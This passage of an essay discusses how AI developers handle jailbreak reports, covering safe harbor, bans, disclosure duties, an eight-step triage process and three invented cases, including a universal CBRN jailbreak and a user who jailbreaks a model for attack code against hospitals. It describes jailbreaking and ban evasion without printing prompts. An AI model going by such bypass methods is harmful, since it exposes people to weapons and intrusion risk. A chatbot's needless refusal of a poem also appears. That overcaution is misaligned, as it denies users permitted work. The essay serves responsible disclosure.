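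HackerOne applies its older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, to new programmes by default, but companies must opt in to the AI version. Those that do display a badge on their HackerOne page, so researchers can check before they start testing. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but doesn't name any AI developer that had adopted the AI safe harbor. CyberScoop wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over their own research programmes, and neither company answered its questions.

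### Whether to ban people who report

Anyone can claim good faith, including an extortionist who boasts about his bug bounties. A developer that believed every such claim would be easy to fool, so there is a real case for banning people even when their intentions are unclear.

Anthropic closed the accounts of several life scientists in 2026 without knowing whether they meant harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One of them wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and escapes immunity, which can be legitimate science. But the researchers had got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Waiting for proof of intent would be reckless if the worst outcome is an epidemic.

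A general amnesty for people who report would also be easy to exploit. Somebody could use a jailbreak for weeks and report it on the day they expected the company to notice.

The effect of bans is less clear. Southen finished his project on new accounts, and Boko Haram's units also switched accounts. The researchers testing Ernie cut their experiment short and did not describe trying to evade the suspensions. These cases suggest that bans mostly stop people who respect them, though they make bans look weaker than they are, because someone whom a ban stopped for good would leave no such story behind. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published figures on how many banned users return or how often appeals succeed.

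The case for leniency is that a finder who expects a ban can easily post the jailbreak on X instead of reporting it, or sell it to a criminal who may pay. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who told only close friends what they had found, or who chose milder subjects to stay out of trouble. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who wanted a safe harbor, and the Copyright Office found many examples of jailbreak research that had met no apparent obstacle. The accounts also describe researchers staying silent rather than selling what they found. There seems to be no documented case of a researcher selling a jailbreak for fear of a ban, though a seller would be unlikely to disclose it.

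A sensible rule would be for the company not to hold the report, or the testing it required, against the finder, and to treat everything else in the account as though no report had arrived. Honest finders would then risk little by reporting, and nobody could use a report to escape the consequences of other misuse. The rule's weakness is that a report draws attention to an account that the company might otherwise never have examined. People with something to hide will therefore keep quiet unless they can report anonymously, which would at least let the company learn of the jailbreak.

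### What the finder owes in return

This protection is reasonable only if finders limit the danger they create. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quotes it, allows only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. For a jailbreak, that means very few dangerous answers. If a prompt works five times out of five, the finder can already be 95% confident that it works more than half the time, because a prompt with a 55% success rate would work five times in a row only about 5% of the time. The developer can measure the rate more precisely on its own computers. An invited tester may need many more answers, which is acceptable because the company has asked for them.

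The finder should also redact the model's answers. A screenshot with the ingredients, quantities and sequence of steps blacked out still shows that the model didn't refuse, and the developer can regenerate the rest from the prompt. Unredacted copies tend to end up in a phone's cloud backup or a shared laboratory folder, so it is best to delete them as soon as the developer confirms that it can reproduce the result.

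Keeping the material private is harder than it sounds, because finders like to discuss their discoveries with each other. While the prompt still works, they should send it only to the developers whose models it affects or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. They needn't share a dangerous answer with anyone except a specialist who has to judge it. Longpre and colleagues' draft also asks finders to report promptly and to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposes someone else's private data, the finder should stop, report it and delete every copy.

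### Eight steps for the developer

Developers can handle a jailbreak report in the same order that software companies handle reports of security flaws, with some changes because a jailbreak consists of words and the person who reports it may look like an attacker.

1. Acknowledge the report. A person replies within a few days, or within hours if the report mentions weapons. The reply tells the finder to stop testing and explains what will happen to their account. Staff also mark the account, so that an automatic system doesn't ban the finder while they are still reading.
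2. Reproduce the jailbreak on the version the finder used. If it fails, they ask for the missing details before closing the report.
3. Grade it by what it adds to an attacker's abilities. The graders shouldn't know who sent it, since a rude teenager's jailbreak is as dangerous as a professor's.
4. Contain it. For a severe jailbreak, the developer blocks the whole subject temporarily, accepting that this will inconvenience honest users, and searches its logs for other people who have used the method.
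5. Fix it with something more precise, and then lift the temporary block.
6. Retest with variations of the prompt and with harmless requests. The finder knows the method best and may be willing to try again, with permission.
7. Tell the finder the grade, the reason for it, what has changed and when they may publish. Someone whose report led to no change needs the explanation most, because they are the likeliest to post the prompt in frustration.
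8. Credit the finder, under a pseudonym if they prefer, and pay whatever the programme promised.

The three cases below are invented.

### A rude birthday poem

Marek asks a chatbot for a rude birthday poem about his brother, and it refuses. He finds a wording that works and posts a screenshot of the prompt and the poem on Reddit. He hasn't reported anything to the developer, but an employee sees the post, thanks him and asks for the beginning of the conversation, which he had cropped out.

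Staff get the same poem on the second try. The poem is harmless, but the wording that produced it might also unlock harmful responses, so they try that wording on the company's standard set of dangerous requests. It fails on all of them, and the jailbreak gets the lowest grade.

The chatbot's mistake was refusing, so there is nothing to contain, and the fix is to let it write rude poems. When staff retest it, they check that it still won't write abuse for someone to send to a classmate. The employee replies under Marek's post that the chatbot should have written his poem the first time, which is probably all the credit he wants.

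Marek broke the terms of service, but a ban would punish him for a poem that the company now allows, and other users would learn not to answer employees' questions.

If the wording had worked on the dangerous requests, the employee would have asked Marek privately to take the post down, without explaining exactly what else the prompt unlocked. The developer would also have had to act quickly, since the prompt was already public. Marek still wouldn't have deserved a ban, because he had no way of knowing that the prompt worked on those requests.

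### A universal CBRN jailbreak

Hana is a virologist who is not in a bounty programme. She finds a prompt on her ordinary account that gets detailed answers about biological weapons, then tries it with one question each on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works for all three. She stops there, blacks out the answers and emails the developer's safety address.

Hana looks like a terrorist to an automatic monitor. If it has already banned her, she can't use a feedback button inside the product, so the developer needs a contact address that works without an account. Users also need a way to appeal without an account. According to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, Claude users have to log in with the suspended account to reach the appeal form, which is a problem for anyone who can't log in.

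A staff member replies within two hours, offers an encrypted channel for the prompt, and confirms in writing that the company won't sue her or close her account over the tests she has described. By evening the company has reproduced the result, and outside specialists have judged the answers accurate. That night the company gives the jailbreak the highest grade and starts blocking most questions about dangerous pathogens, which prevents some biology students from finishing their homework. Investigators find two other accounts using similar wording in the logs and look into them separately.

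Three weeks later, a new classifier passes the retest and the company removes the broad block. It tells Hana this and asks whether she has warned other developers. She has sent the prompt to two developers whose models also failed. The company then offers her a bounty on condition that she never mentions the jailbreak.

The company may attach conditions to money, but its promise about Hana's account and lawsuits shouldn't depend on whether she accepts them. She turns the money down and agrees to wait until the other two developers have had their 90 days. She then publishes the dates, the subjects and the grade under her own name, but not the prompt.

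### A report from an account that had used the jailbreak

A third report comes from an account under a false name. The prompt it describes gets the model to write attack code. Over the previous six weeks, the account has used that prompt for 140 requests, nearly all about getting into the network of one hospital chain. The report arrived the day after a classifier update began to block some of those requests.

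The developer should treat the jailbreak exactly as it treated Hana's. The flaw is real no matter who reports it, and other people may know about it. Staff acknowledge the report, reproduce the bypass, grade it, and block it while they work on a fix. In this case, they also warn the hospitals, which may already have an intruder in their systems.

People who aren't handling the repair need to investigate the account. They suspend it at once, because each further answer might help with a break-in, and ask the user for an explanation. The number of requests doesn't show what the user intended, since a graduate student building a test set might also send 140 harmful requests. But the student's requests would cover many subjects, while these concern the same target week after week. A student who had gone too far would deserve a warning and a copy of the rules. A security tester working for the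 hospitals could name someone there for the investigators to call.

This user doesn't answer. The developer closes the account, passes the evidence to the police and pays no bounty, which would reward an apparent criminal for giving up a tool that had begun to fail. It still tells the user that it received the report and fixed the flaw. It also explains that it closed the account because of the earlier requests, not the report, and how to appeal. It doesn't reveal which signs made it suspicious.

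Some people in the same position will hear of this and never report. The developer will probably miss only a few jailbreaks as a result, because a person who is attacking hospitals has little reason to disclose a working method. If the user appeals, someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, with access to the logs.
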